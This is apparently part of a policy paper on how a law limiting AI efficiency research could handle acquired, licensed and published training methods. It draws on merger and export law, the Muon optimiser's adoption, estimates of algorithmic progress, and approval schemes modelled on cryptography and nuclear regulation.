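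Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's staff and paid for a non-exclusive licence to its intellectual property. It made a separate payment to Inflection, which agreed with its shareholders not to sue over the hiring. Microsoft also increased Inflection's credit line and lent back some of the engineers it had hired, so that Inflection's new staff could keep its products running.

British law defines an enterprise as the activities of a business, or part of them, so a merger can happen without the sale of a company. But a buyer that obtains only "bare assets", such as equipment or workers it could have found separately on the open market, has not acquired an enterprise. The CMA asks whether the assets were worth more together because the business had already combined them, and whether the business's activities continue under the new owner.

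Microsoft argued that it had obtained only bare assets. Each employee had chosen to resign and accept an individual offer, and no offer depended on how many colleagues accepted. Inflection still owned its products and could license its technology to anyone. Microsoft said it had taken the licence so that its new employees could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit.

The CMA looked at the substance of the deal rather than its form. Microsoft gained a team with shared know-how, existing projects and established ways of working, which it could not have got by hiring the same number of people who had never worked together. The CMA said the team and its know-how would have counted as an enterprise even without the licence. It also found that Microsoft made its job offers only after Inflection agreed to waive its claims, which weakened the argument that this was ordinary recruitment.

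The CMA therefore had the power to review the deal, but cleared it in September 2024 because Inflection was a weak competitor. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, received less than 5 percent of UK visits to the chatbots in the CMA's data, and rivals could copy its best features.

That result shows why a research limit can't rely on merger control. A merger authority assesses whether a deal will harm competition, but a start-up with no customers may pose no such threat and still own a method that doubles a developer's effective compute. The regulator of a compute cap could use the CMA's test to identify a team acquisition, but would have to assess the acquisition's effect on effective compute rather than on competition.

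Authorities elsewhere in Europe also thought the deal was a merger, but they could not act on it. Seven EU countries had asked the European Commission to examine it. In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, that the Commission may not review a merger at the request of a country that lacks the power to review it itself. The seven countries withdrew their requests and the Commission closed its inquiry. In November, Germany's competition authority said it had no jurisdiction because Inflection had done too little business in Germany.

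American authorities have studied these arrangements and opened investigations. In a January 2025 report on partnerships between the largest cloud companies and AI developers, Federal Trade Commission staff warned that a partnership can give a cloud company access to sensitive technical information that others lack (FTC, 2025). In September 2026, Stanciuc reported in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that the department was examining whether Nvidia had designed the deal to avoid antitrust review. According to the Free Press Journal's *US Justice Department Probes Nvidia's Licensing Deal With Groq*, Nvidia replied that the arrangement supports innovation, and Groq continues to operate independently.

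Merger law also depends on a change in who controls a business, which makes it a poor tool for long partnerships. In the Inflection decision, the CMA treated OpenAI's products as Microsoft's because Microsoft's 2019 investment had let it materially influence OpenAI's policy. Six months later, in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the CMA concluded that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation because Microsoft's influence had not grown into control. Partners can exchange efficiency methods for years without a change of control, so a research limit has to cover licences and joint work as well as acquisitions.

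### Wording from the CHIPS Act

The CHIPS Act of 2022 pays companies to make semiconductors in the United States. A company that takes the money may not knowingly do joint research with a "foreign entity of concern", or license technology to or from one, if the technology raises national security concerns. Foreign entities of concern include companies based in China and organisations on certain government lists. The ban applies only to companies that take the money, just as a limit on licensed developers would apply only to licence holders.

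*Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), a rule from the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines "joint research" as any research and development that "two or more parties" undertake together, including in a joint venture. The rule takes its definition of a joint venture from an antitrust statute that does not require the parties to set up a company. An agreement to exchange research information can qualify as a joint venture.

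"Technology licensing" means an express or implied agreement by which one party's rights in trade secrets or know-how "are sold, licensed or otherwise made available" to another. An AI rule could adapt the two definitions as follows:

> A licensed developer shall not knowingly undertake covered research jointly with any other person, or obtain from any other person, by express or implied agreement, rights in trade secrets or know-how that consist of an efficiency method.

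In this sentence, the words on joint research cover future work by the developer and the start-up together, while the words on trade secrets and know-how cover methods the start-up has already finished. "Otherwise made available" in the original would probably also cover a promise not to sue, like the one Microsoft obtained from Inflection, but an AI rule should mention such promises explicitly.

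NIST's definition of "knowingly" would also work well. It includes being aware that something is very likely true, and a court can infer that awareness from a person's "willful avoidance of facts". A developer could not avoid the rule by buying a training program that needs half as many operations and asking the seller not to explain why.

The exceptions need more changes. In the consultation on the proposed rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association accepted that Congress had meant to restrict joint research and licensing, but complained that the proposal was "overly broad" and covered ordinary business (SIA, 2023). The final rule has five exceptions for joint research and nine for technology licensing. Some would suit AI. For example, the exception for the general licence that comes with a product would let a developer buy standard software.

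The exception for patents would not suit a compute cap. NIST excluded patent licences because patents are already public, which makes sense if the aim is to keep information from a foreign company. Under a compute cap, permission to use a method matters as well as information about it. If the exception remained, a start-up could patent its method and sell licences to every large developer.

A more serious problem is the exception for transfers between related entities, meaning companies under common control. Suppose the law forbids a developer to license a method from a start-up, so the developer buys all the start-up's shares instead. The purchase doesn't transfer the start-up's trade secrets, because the start-up still owns them. When the start-up later passes the method to its new parent, the two companies are related and the exception applies. An AI rule should limit this exception to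 companies that were already in the group when they found the method.

The CHIPS rule also protects joint research and licences that were under way before the government identified the technology as a concern, if the company's funding agreement lists them. One commenter warned that companies might rush into new projects and claim they had planned them earlier. A licensing regulator could likewise have each developer list its existing technology licences when it first applies. Any licence missing from the list would need approval.

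### Duties that follow a model to its buyer

New York's first version of the RAISE Act had a different kind of transfer rule. Under an early State Senate print of the bill, if a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model and kept none, the buyer would become the "large developer" and take on the Act's duties. Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* confirms that the clause was still in the bill lawmakers passed in June 2025.

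The amended Act, in the New York State Senate's 2026 text, no longer has a clause that makes the buyer of a model a developer. It does require a large developer to renew its disclosure statement when a model's ownership changes. A buyer that fine-tunes the model might still become a developer, because the Act adds the computing power used for later changes to that used for the original training run.

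Even the original clause would do little to support a limit on research. It applied only if the seller kept no rights, and in all four AI deals above, the start-up kept its technology and granted a non-exclusive licence. The clause also solved a different problem, in which a model's new owner had no duties. A licensed developer that buys an efficiency method already has duties, and the question is whether those duties cover research that someone else did earlier.

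### Found in March, bought in June

Suppose an unlicensed start-up discovers in March that a change to the training procedure halves the compute needed. It has tested the method only on small models. A licensed developer buys the start-up in June and plans to begin a training run at the cap of 10^26 operations in September. The rules could ban the purchase, require approval, bar the developer from using the method, or restrict only the research the start-up's team does after the sale closes.

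| Drafting choice | Purchase in June | Use in the September run | More efficiency research by the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the deal | Unlawful | Not possible through the deal | Lawful, because the start-up stays independent |
| Notice and approval | Lawful if the regulator agrees | Depends on the conditions | Unlawful after closing |
| Bar on use | Lawful | Unlawful | Unlawful after closing |
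| Limit on work after closing | Lawful | Lawful if the method needs no more research | Unlawful after closing |

The simplest wording would ban a licensed developer from acquiring any company that has done covered research. This would stop the June purchase, but also many harmless ones. For example, a developer could not buy a start-up for its models that read medical scans if the start-up had spent a few weeks making its training cheaper. The ban would also have to cover asset sales, licences and team hires, or the developer would change the form of the deal.

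Another problem with a ban on hiring is that it restricts the researchers, who have broken no law. An individual researcher who answers a job advertisement should be free to move. Judging by the Inflection deal, a team acquisition differs from ordinary recruitment in that the new employer pays the old one, takes a licence or a promise not to sue, and makes offers to most of the people on a project at about the same time. The payment is probably the best evidence, since companies don't usually pay a rival when they hire its staff.

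**Notice and approval.** The developer would describe the method to the regulator in June and wait for an answer. The regulator could refuse, or approve the purchase only if the start-up first sold the method to an unlicensed company. It could also halve the developer's cap so that using the method would not change the developer's effective compute.

The developer would have a reason to understate the gain from a start-up's method, but a sale provides better evidence of the gain than an internal discovery does, because the start-up wants to convince the developer that the method works. The regulator could ask for the test results the start-up showed the developer and for the developer's own calculation of the price.

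The regulator has to approve a deal before it closes, because a court can't make engineers forget a method they have learned. The CMA reached its decision on Inflection about 24 weeks after Microsoft announced the hiring, and by then the team had been working on Microsoft's products for months. A developer's engineers can also learn a method during negotiations, when they examine the code to see whether it is worth buying. Until the regulator approves the deal, only outside experts should see the method, and they should tell the developer how well it works without revealing how it works.

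**A bar on use** would let the developer buy the start-up in June for its staff or its other products, but require it to train its September model without the method. Innocent acquisitions could go ahead without the regulator reviewing every deal. But the regulator would have to check what the developer did inside a large training program, where the people who know the method may be helping to design the run.

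A bar on use could also help a developer keep a method from others, because the developer could still buy the exclusive rights and refuse to license them. Rivals, hospitals and small firms would then be unable to use the method. If lawmakers choose this option, they should require the developer to leave the rights with someone who is free to license the method to users who are not licensed developers.

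**A limit on work after closing** would restrict only what the team does as part of the developer. The case for leaving the March discovery alone is that it was lawful when the start-up made it. This option is the easiest to defend as fair, since nobody's past research changes its legal status. The CMA found that AI technology can quickly become obsolete unless a skilled team keeps developing it, so a developer that is barred from continuing the team's research loses much of what it paid for.

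A finished method that halves training compute is still valuable on its own. A developer could buy several such methods from different start-ups and combine them without doing any efficiency research itself.

In the example, the outcome depends on whether the method is finished. It has worked only on small models, so the developer will need to run experiments before using it in the September run. NIST's definition of research and development includes extending earlier findings "into practical application", with experimental testing of models. If the AI rule used that definition, those experiments would be covered research and the developer could not do them.

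The developer would then ask the start-up to finish the tests before closing. It might sign a letter of intent in April, lend the start-up chips in May and take over a proven method in June. Microsoft and Inflection had a letter of intent on 1 March 2024, more than two weeks before the announcement, and Microsoft had already invested in Inflection and lent to it. The limit should therefore start from the first agreement or written offer between the two companies. From that date, tests the start-up runs for the buyer should count as the buyer's own research, as a contractor's tests would.

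A joint venture would lead to a similar result. If the developer and the start-up agreed in June to test the method together, the tests would be joint research, but the March discovery would not. The developer would still need permission to use the original method, and a rule on licensing could stop it from getting that permission.

### Rewards, exits and the existing lead

The argument for restricting purchases is that licensed developers would pay the most for an efficiency method. If a developer spends $1 billion on a training run, a method that gives the same performance with half the compute could save it up to $500 million. Fifty smaller firms that each spend $2 million would save $50 million altogether, and a start-up selling the method would have to negotiate with all of them.

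This difference affects whether anyone pays for the research. Say a project costs $20 million and has a one in ten chance of success. If a licensed developer would pay $300 million for the method, the expected income is:

0.1 × $300 million = $30 million

That is enough to attract an investor. If the start-up could sell only to unlicensed firms for $40 million, the expected income would be $4 million and the project would lose money. A purchase ban would therefore discourage the research as well as the sale. People who want to slow frontier AI development would see that as a benefit, because independent firms would otherwise have a financial incentive to do the research that licensed developers are barred from doing.

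Opponents reply that start-ups need buyers. Most investors in successful start-ups get their money back by selling the company, and the large AI developers are among the richest buyers. A purchase ban would reduce the value of companies that do some efficiency research for ordinary reasons, such as being unable to afford many chips. It might also lead a foreign developer outside the licensing system to buy the method, or the founders to publish it to build their reputations, in which case every licensed developer could read it.

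The purchase ban would also help whichever licensed developer was already ahead. Suppose two developers train at the same cap, but one has secret methods that give it an effective compute of 4 × 10^26 operations, while the other has 10^26. The weaker developer isn't allowed to do efficiency research, and if it can't buy methods either, the four-to-one gap may last as long as the rule does. The ban would also stop the leader from buying a promising start-up before it became a rival, but that start-up would still need a licence and thousands of chips to compete. The ban would therefore probably do more to protect existing leads than to protect new rivals, at least in the first few years.

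Officials in Washington already suspect the large companies of wanting this result. AI companies have asked for an antitrust exemption so that they can agree to slow development, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has also questioned the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). A statutory limit would not need that exemption because it would not depend on an agreement between competitors. But if the leading developers supported a purchase ban, lawmakers would have good reason to ask what those developers gained from it.

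Approval with a lower cap answers much of this objection. The developer could still buy the method and train a model of the same quality with half the compute, so the start-up would still have a rich customer. But the developer could not use the method to train a stronger model than before. The price would fall, because developers probably value extra capability more than savings, but it would stay above what fifty small firms could pay. The weaker developer still could not catch up by buying methods, unless the regulator let it keep its old cap until its effective compute matched the leader's. Most regulators would find that hard to justify under a law meant to slow progress at the frontier.

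A rule along these lines could read:

> A licensed developer must not, without the regulator's prior approval, knowingly obtain an unpublished efficiency method that another person developed, whether by buying a company or its assets, taking a licence or a promise not to sue, or hiring the people who developed it under an arrangement with their employer.

This wording covers the June purchase and all four non-exclusive licences in the table, insofar as they included efficiency methods. It does not cover ordinary recruitment or the purchase of companies whose methods are already public. A patent licence would need approval only while the patent application was secret, so a drafter who wanted to control permission to use a method, as well as information about it, would have to add patented methods explicitly.

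The regulator would also need a threshold, or it would have to review every small improvement in every acquired program. A threshold for each deal would be easy to avoid. If a developer separately bought seven methods that each cut compute by 10 percent, and the savings combined fully, it would need only 0.9^7, or about 48 percent, of the original compute. The threshold should therefore apply to the total gain from all the methods a developer obtains over several years.

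## Whether using a published method counts as research

A threshold on the methods a developer buys doesn't cover published methods, which it can read for free. If someone outside a licensed developer publishes a way to halve training compute, the developer's engineers may want to use it in their next run. A ban on efficiency research could apply to them even though they didn't discover the method, because a published method rarely works in a large training run without further experiments, and it is hard to say why those experiments aren't research.

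Discovering a method means finding out that an idea saves compute. Reproducing it means repeating the published tests, and adapting it means changing it until it works on the developer's own models and chips. In routine use, engineers already trust the method and select it as they would any other setting.

### From a blog post to a large training run

The history of Muon shows how much work can lie between discovery and routine use. Muon is an optimiser, the part of a training program that calculates how to change the model's parameters (the numbers it learns) after each batch of data. AdamW was the default optimiser for nearly a decade, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Keller Jordan and colleagues described Muon in a 2024 blog post. Muon adjusts the changes to each matrix of parameters so that a few directions don't dominate the learning, and it did well on small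 language models.

*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese developer Moonshot AI made Muon work on larger models. At first, Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as the models and the amount of data grew, and some parameters became too large for the chips to store precisely. The engineers added weight decay, a standard feature of AdamW that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero. To test this, they trained a model with 800 million parameters once with AdamW, once with the original Muon and once with the changed version. The model trained with the changed version made the smallest errors.

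They also found that the size of Muon's changes depended on the shape of the matrix, so that large matrices learned too slowly and small ones became unstable. After comparing three corrections, they settled on this formula:

original Muon: new *W* = *W* − *η* × *O*

Moonshot's version: new *W* = *W* − *η* × (0.2 × √max(*A*, *B*) × *O* + *λ* × *W*)

*W* is the matrix, with *A* rows and *B* columns, *O* is the change Muon computes, *η* is the step size and *λ* is the strength of the weight decay. The factor of 0.2 makes the changes about as large as AdamW's, so the engineers could reuse the settings they had tuned for AdamW.

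The new formula is only slightly longer, but Moonshot also had to write new software. The usual way of dividing an optimiser's work gives each chip only part of a matrix, and Muon needs the whole matrix. Moonshot then compared the two optimisers at five model sizes and found that Muon needed about 52 percent of AdamW's compute. It went on to train a model called Moonlight with Muon on 5.7 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and a model of the same design with AdamW on 1.2 trillion.

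The table estimates the compute for the main experiments at six operations per token for each parameter in use, a common rule of thumb.

| Training | Approximate operations | Share of the Moonlight run |
|---|---|---|
| Three runs to test weight decay | 1.4 × 10^21 | 2 percent |
| Both optimisers at five model sizes | 1.4 × 10^21 | 2 percent |
| AdamW twin of Moonlight | 1.6 × 10^22 | 21 percent |
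| Moonlight | 7.7 × 10^22 | 100 percent |

The experiments used about a quarter as much compute as the final run, excluding the search for good AdamW settings and any failed attempts. Most of that compute went to training a matching model with AdamW, which a developer in a hurry could have skipped.

Later adopters started from Moonshot's work but still made changes. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) took roughly 10^25 operations to train, over a hundred times as many as Moonlight. DeepSeek kept the weight decay and the rescaling, but changed the calculation that produces *O* from five steps to ten, in two stages. Moonshot had tried ten steps and seen no improvement in the model. By September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported that another version, which treats parts of the attention mechanism separately, performed better than the original.

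*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports tests on models of 30 and 72 billion parameters that mostly favoured Muon, although one type of layer trained better with AdamW. It can also take many experiments to check whether a reported gain is real. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) describes 81 runs on very small models to check one variant of Muon, and concludes that most of the variant's advantage came from comparing it with a poorly tuned baseline.

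### Where research ends and use begins

The table applies three possible bans to the stages of this history, as if each company involved held a licence.

| Activity | Example | Ban on discovery | Ban on experiments | Ban on adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovering | Jordan's group devises Muon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reproducing | A developer repeats the small tests | No | Yes | No |
| Adapting | Moonshot adds weight decay and rescaling | Disputed | Yes | Once the result goes into a real run |
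| Routine use | A developer copies DeepSeek's settings | No | No | Yes |

Adapting is disputed because Moonshot discovered something too. It learned why Muon failed on larger models and how to correct it, and others now use the correction. Under the CHIPS Act rule's broad definition of research, all of Moonshot's tests would count. A drafter who wants that result should say so directly:

> Covered research includes any experiment to find out whether, or how well, an efficiency method works in the licensed developer's own systems, even if the method is published.

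This wording would have stopped Moonshot in 2025. It would do less to stop a developer now, because Moonshot has released its code and DeepSeek has published its formula with the exact numbers. A ban on experiments therefore delays the use of a new method until someone the rule doesn't cover has published complete instructions for it.

A developer could also use a new method in a full training run without testing it first, and learn from the result. It would have no otherwise identical model trained with AdamW for comparison, but it could compare the new model with last year's. This would effectively be an experiment, though an expensive one if the method failed.

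The rule is also hard to apply to a training run already under way. If the run becomes unstable, the engineers may have to try several fixes in a few hours, and one of them may also save compute. The rule should let them rescue the run but require them to record what they changed. At some companies, training and research are hardly distinct. Microsoft AI (2026), for example, describes its approach to training as "empirically-driven iterative improvements" to the model's design and data.

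### The argument for covering adoption

A limit on efficiency research is meant to slow the growth of effective compute. A published method raises effective compute as much as a secret one, so a rule that covers only discovery leaves some of that growth unrestricted. Supporters of a wider rule conclude that it should also cover adoption.

The first premise holds if the rule is meant to support a compute cap, but a legislature might have other aims. It might want to stop the richest companies from using thousands of researchers and chips to search for better methods, or to stop any of them from gaining a secret lead. A ban on discovering methods would serve either aim without a ban on using published ones, and a method that every developer can read gives none of them a secret lead.

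The second premise is largely a matter of arithmetic. At a cap of 10^26 operations, Muon's reported saving would raise effective compute to about 1.9 × 10^26, whoever found the method. However, gains from different methods don't simply multiply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured several well-known improvements separately and then together. The separate results implied a combined gain of 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. A published method may therefore add little for a developer that already has a secret one for the same purpose.

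Some methods are also more useful to large developers. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* interprets their results as a 6.3-fold saving in computation at 10^15 operations and a 26-fold saving at 3 × 10^16. If the savings from other methods also grow with scale, a public paper helps a licensed developer more than it helps the small firms that read it.

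A ban on discovery therefore misses something, but that alone doesn't mean the law should ban adoption. That also depends on how much the ban on discovery misses and on the drawbacks of a wider ban.

### Objections to a ban on use

Unlicensed developers could still use the method. Supporters of a ban can answer that these developers can't train the largest models and so would build weaker models with it, but this limit matters less each year as efficiency improves. With a licensing threshold of 10^25 operations and a cap of 10^26, unlicensed developers whose efficiency improved threefold a year would make up the tenfold difference in about two years if licensed developers adopted nothing new. After that, the licensed developers would have the weaker models. A complete ban on adoption can therefore last only if the licensing threshold falls as efficiency rises.

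The same problem arises between countries, perhaps sooner. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. Moonshot and DeepSeek could keep improving Muon without an American licence.

A rule on adoption would not require staff to forget papers they have read, because it applies to the program that trains the model. Patent law already works this way. A company can infringe a patent it has never read, because infringement depends on what the product does. But a patent defines its invention in numbered claims, which an AI paper lacks. Engineers who know why Muon works might write an optimiser that spreads learning in a similar way by a different calculation, and the regulator would have to decide whether that was the same method. Methods can also change quickly, as DeepSeek's versions show.

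Some efficiency methods also make models safer or cheaper to run. DeepSeek chose Muon partly because it makes training more stable, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that Moonshot's later model Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in error. This kind of stability keeps a training run from failing, but it has little to do with whether the finished model behaves safely. Still, a developer whose runs fail less often wastes less electricity, and a model that costs less to run is cheaper to test.

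A drafter could restrict only methods that save training compute and exempt those that make models more efficient to run. This would protect much useful work. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the algorithms for running open models become about three times as efficient each year. But savings in training and in operation are hard to separate. With very long texts, DeepSeek's largest V4 model needs only 27 percent as many operations per token as its predecessor because of a new attention design, which is part of the model from the start of training. DeepSeek also expects the saving to let its models reason for longer, which would make them more capable, so exempting such methods could undermine a law meant to limit capability.

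A more serious objection is that such a rule would encourage secrecy. A regulator can look for a published method by name, but may not know that a secret one exists. Developers would also have a reason to stop publishing, since a report like DeepSeek's would be evidence against the company that wrote it. Outside researchers would then learn less about how companies build frontier models. A legislature could require licensed developers to describe their training methods to the regulator in confidence. That would help with honest companies, but a dishonest one would still be safer using a method nobody else had heard of.

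The last objection is that a ban on discovery may be enough if developers find most of their gains themselves.

### How fast efficiency improves, and who finds the gains

Recent estimates of efficiency progress differ widely, partly because they measure different things. The last column shows how long a tenfold gain would take at each rate, because tenfold is the difference between the licensing threshold and the cap in the example above.

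| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Time to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public training recipes and datasets, 2019 to 2025, in small models | 1.57 times | 5 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known improvements from 2012 to 2023, projected to large models | About 2.1 times | 3 years |
| Epoch AI | All training, including later stages such as learning to reason | About 10 times (range 2 to 50) | 1 year (7 months to 3 years) |
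| MIRI Technical Governance Team | Compute needed to match a capability that others have already reached | 16 to 60 times | 7 to 10 months |

The best-known earlier figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by the research group Epoch AI, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction per year. Epoch AI is now more suspicious of such numbers. Its newer figure, tenfold per year, is a best guess with an 80 percent range, and the group warns that one critic's correction to the older method could make the growth rate up to nine times slower.

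The highest estimate, from MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. In the LessWrong discussion under that piece, a reader objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used far more compute than necessary, making later models look very efficient by comparison. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the usual figures for training efficiency are misleading even when they agree.

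No study directly measures how much of the gain comes from secret work. Researchers can rerun only methods they know about, so their experiments mostly cover published ones. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with a public recipe and a public dataset from each of several years. Moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while the newer recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

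Patel and Han say their estimate of 1.57 times a year is lower than the older estimate of about three times partly because their models were too small to benefit from some improvements and they left out others, such as better ways of dividing text into tokens. The difference therefore can't all be attributed to secret research.

Gundlach and colleagues provide a second rough check. The older method implied a total gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023, and they could account for 3,360 times, which leaves a factor of about 6.5. Even if all of that came from unpublished work, it would be less than a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale, the usual way to divide up gains that multiply. But developers published more in those years than they do now, so the unpublished share may have grown since.

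The move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data together made up 88 percent of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, again on a logarithmic scale. Google researchers published the first in 2017, and DeepMind published the second in 2022. Both companies made these discoveries in-house, so a ban on discovery at large developers would have prevented both, but it would not have stopped Jordan's group from publishing Muon.

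The role of training data is the best reason to think that much algorithmic progress now stays inside companies. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, attributes most of this progress to better data. Epoch AI finds the argument plausible, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Much of what they buy or make is presumably private. Public datasets, however, are easier to adopt than an optimiser, because a developer can often download one and train on it with few changes. If the rule counts better data as an efficiency method, a ban on experiments would do little to slow the use of public datasets.

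DeepSeek's position suggests how far a company can get with published methods. It publishes its main techniques, and its V4 report puts its reasoning models about three to six months behind the best closed ones. Some of that lag must come from secret methods and some probably comes from having fewer chips, but the report doesn't separate the two causes.

A cap on the size of training runs might also lower these annual rates. Between 2012 and 2023 developers used more compute every year, which increased the benefit of any method that works better at scale. Gundlach and colleagues show that one sequence of growing models seems to improve by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but its gain over ordinary transformers stays at a constant factor of two. Once a cap stops training runs from growing, the part of the gain that comes from scale stops growing too. Researchers may also miss methods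 that work well only in large tests.

Muon's value at the cap is uncertain. In Moonshot's fitted curves, AdamW improves slightly faster than Muon as compute increases, so Muon's advantage would shrink in larger runs. But the difference is tiny and based on five small models, which is too little evidence to predict the result of a run of 10^26 operations. *Tune the Baseline First* found the opposite pattern: the variant it tested had a small but real advantage that grew with model size.

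On this evidence, a ban on discovery alone would slow licensed developers but leave them a large and continuing supply of gains from published methods. Extending the ban to experiments on published methods would cut off much of that supply at first, because new methods usually need adapting. It would also avoid punishing a company for using methods that have become standard. Developers could still use complete public recipes and datasets, and a legislature could limit that use by [adjusting the cap or approving methods individually] rather than banning it entirely.

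### What the published-information exclusion settles

Developers might reply that the law already treats published information as free for anyone to use. The American Export Administration Regulations do exclude published technology and software, except for some encryption software. The regulations count material as "published" once the public can obtain it without restrictions on passing it on, for example in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. An American engineer can therefore send the Muon paper to a company on the Entity List. This exclusion is separate from the one for university research.

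Controls on sending information do little good once anyone can download it, but that reasoning doesn't apply to controls on using it. A company on the US Entity List is allowed to read about the Muon training method, but it still needs a licence to buy the American chips that would make the method valuable.

American arms-export rules explicitly distinguish between reading published information and using it. A company needs approval before it helps a foreign customer design or build a weapon, even if all the information it relies on is in the public domain. Patent law makes a similar distinction.

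A research limit can therefore protect reading and still restrict what goes into a licensed training run:

> Nothing in this Act restricts anyone from obtaining, reading, discussing or sharing published information. Publication does not by itself permit a licensed developer to use an efficiency method in a training run that requires a licence.

The first sentence would also avoid much of the conflict with free-speech law. The second sentence only leaves the question open, and another clause would have to specify which uses are unlawful.

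For a research limit, the export definition of "published" needs one change so that publication begins only when anyone can read the method. The definition currently includes a manuscript that its author has sent to a journal's reviewers in the hope of publication. A developer's scientists often review papers, so they could see a method months before the public and treat it as published.

Software updates are a harder case because a developer could adopt a method through one without anyone deciding to. Moonshot planned to add its version of Muon to Megatron-LM, a free program that many developers use for large training runs. A future update could make a more efficient optimiser the default. A ban on use should therefore apply only if the developer knows it is using the method, but a company that sees its compute needs fall by half after an update could not claim ignorance for long.

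A developer may start from a published model instead of a published method. DeepSeek has released V4's trained parameters, so a company can build on them without repeating the 10^25 operations that produced them. This case should fall under the cap rather than an adoption rule, because the company is using someone else's compute as well as their methods. The original run should count towards the total, as it does under New York's Act when a developer modifies an existing model.

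## Ways to limit what a licensed developer may adopt

A regulator can control which methods go into a licensed training run without finding out who invented them. It could approve methods one by one, review only the changes that matter most, or lower the compute cap as training becomes more efficient. It could also limit how well the trained model performs, an idea that OpenAI and Anthropic debated in November and December 2026. Each of these rules would apply equally to a method from a free paper and one the developer bought in secret.

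### An approved list

The draft treaty would permit training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, but inspectors would examine them. According to Scher and colleagues, the inspectors would verify that each run used only approved methods, for example from a "Whitelist", and no novel algorithms. A novel algorithm would be evidence that somebody had done restricted research.

That inference fails under a rule that binds only licensed developers, because a professor or a small firm may lawfully invent new methods. The list would have to limit use directly, so that a licensed developer could use any listed method, whatever its source, but no unlisted one, even if it was discovered lawfully.

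The regulator would first list the methods each developer already uses, so that training could continue. Before a large run, the developer would describe its optimiser, model design, data preparation and later training stages. Inspectors would compare that description with the list, and then with the program running on the chips. A developer that wanted to use a method not on the list would submit test results and wait for a decision.

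The effect of the list depends on how broadly the regulator writes each entry. An entry containing only the name "Muon" would cover the original optimiser, Moonshot's corrected version and anything else engineers chose to call Muon. If the entry gave Moonshot's exact formula, DeepSeek would have needed permission to change one calculation from five steps to ten. A workable entry would describe what the method does and let the developer vary its settings, as long as the variation saved little extra compute.

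In the treaty, a technical body coordinates the restrictions and their verification, so it is the natural choice to keep the list. A national licensing regulator could keep it instead, but would depend on developers for much of its evidence. A developer might oppose listing a method that would help a rival more than itself. It would also hesitate to nominate its own secret method if listing meant publication. A confidential list for each developer would solve the second problem, but it would also preserve developers' existing leads over their rivals.

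The list would also need a timetable for updates. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) suggests that regulators revisit their standards quarterly or every six months. If efficiency improves threefold a year, it would rise by a factor of about 1.3 between quarterly updates and 1.7 between half-yearly ones. At Epoch AI's estimate of tenfold a year, the factors would be 1.8 and 3.2. Some delay is welcome in a law meant to slow adoption, but the delay would also apply to methods that make training safer.

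Cryptography has had a list like this for decades. American federal agencies must protect sensitive data with algorithms that NIST has approved, whoever invented them. NIST took from 1997 to 2001 to choose the current standard cipher, and from 2016 to 2024 to issue its first main standards for algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. It also certifies products that use the approved algorithms, but the certificate may no longer cover a product after a security fix. Agencies have then had to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a fixed version without a certificate. An AI developer that found a fault in a listed training method could face the same choice.

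### Approval for changes that matter

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't review every change to a nuclear plant. Each plant has a safety analysis report that describes the plant and the accidents it must withstand. Under 10 CFR 50.59, the operator must first check whether a proposed change, or a test or experiment that the report doesn't describe, affects anything in the report.

If the change affects the report, the operator checks it against eight criteria. Four cover changes that would cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident or equipment malfunction. Two others concern a new type of accident and a malfunction with a new result. The last two concern the design limits of the barriers that hold in radioactive material and any departure from the report's calculation methods. If the change meets any of these criteria, or would alter the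 technical specifications attached to the licence, the operator needs a licence amendment before it goes ahead. Otherwise it writes down its reasons, makes the change and sends the Commission a summary at least every two years.

A similar test for AI training could read:

> A licensed developer must get approval before changing its training methods or running an experiment if doing so would (a) raise its efficiency by more than a minimal amount, counting all changes since the regulator's last review; (b) create a kind of capability that its safety assessment did not cover; (c) make the model harder to monitor or control; or (d) change how the developer measures efficiency or capability.

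Item (c) would cover a design in which the model reasons in numbers instead of words, which might save compute but would leave a monitor nothing to read. Item (d) copies the nuclear rule on calculation methods. Without it, a developer could make a change appear minimal by switching to a benchmark on which the change had little effect.

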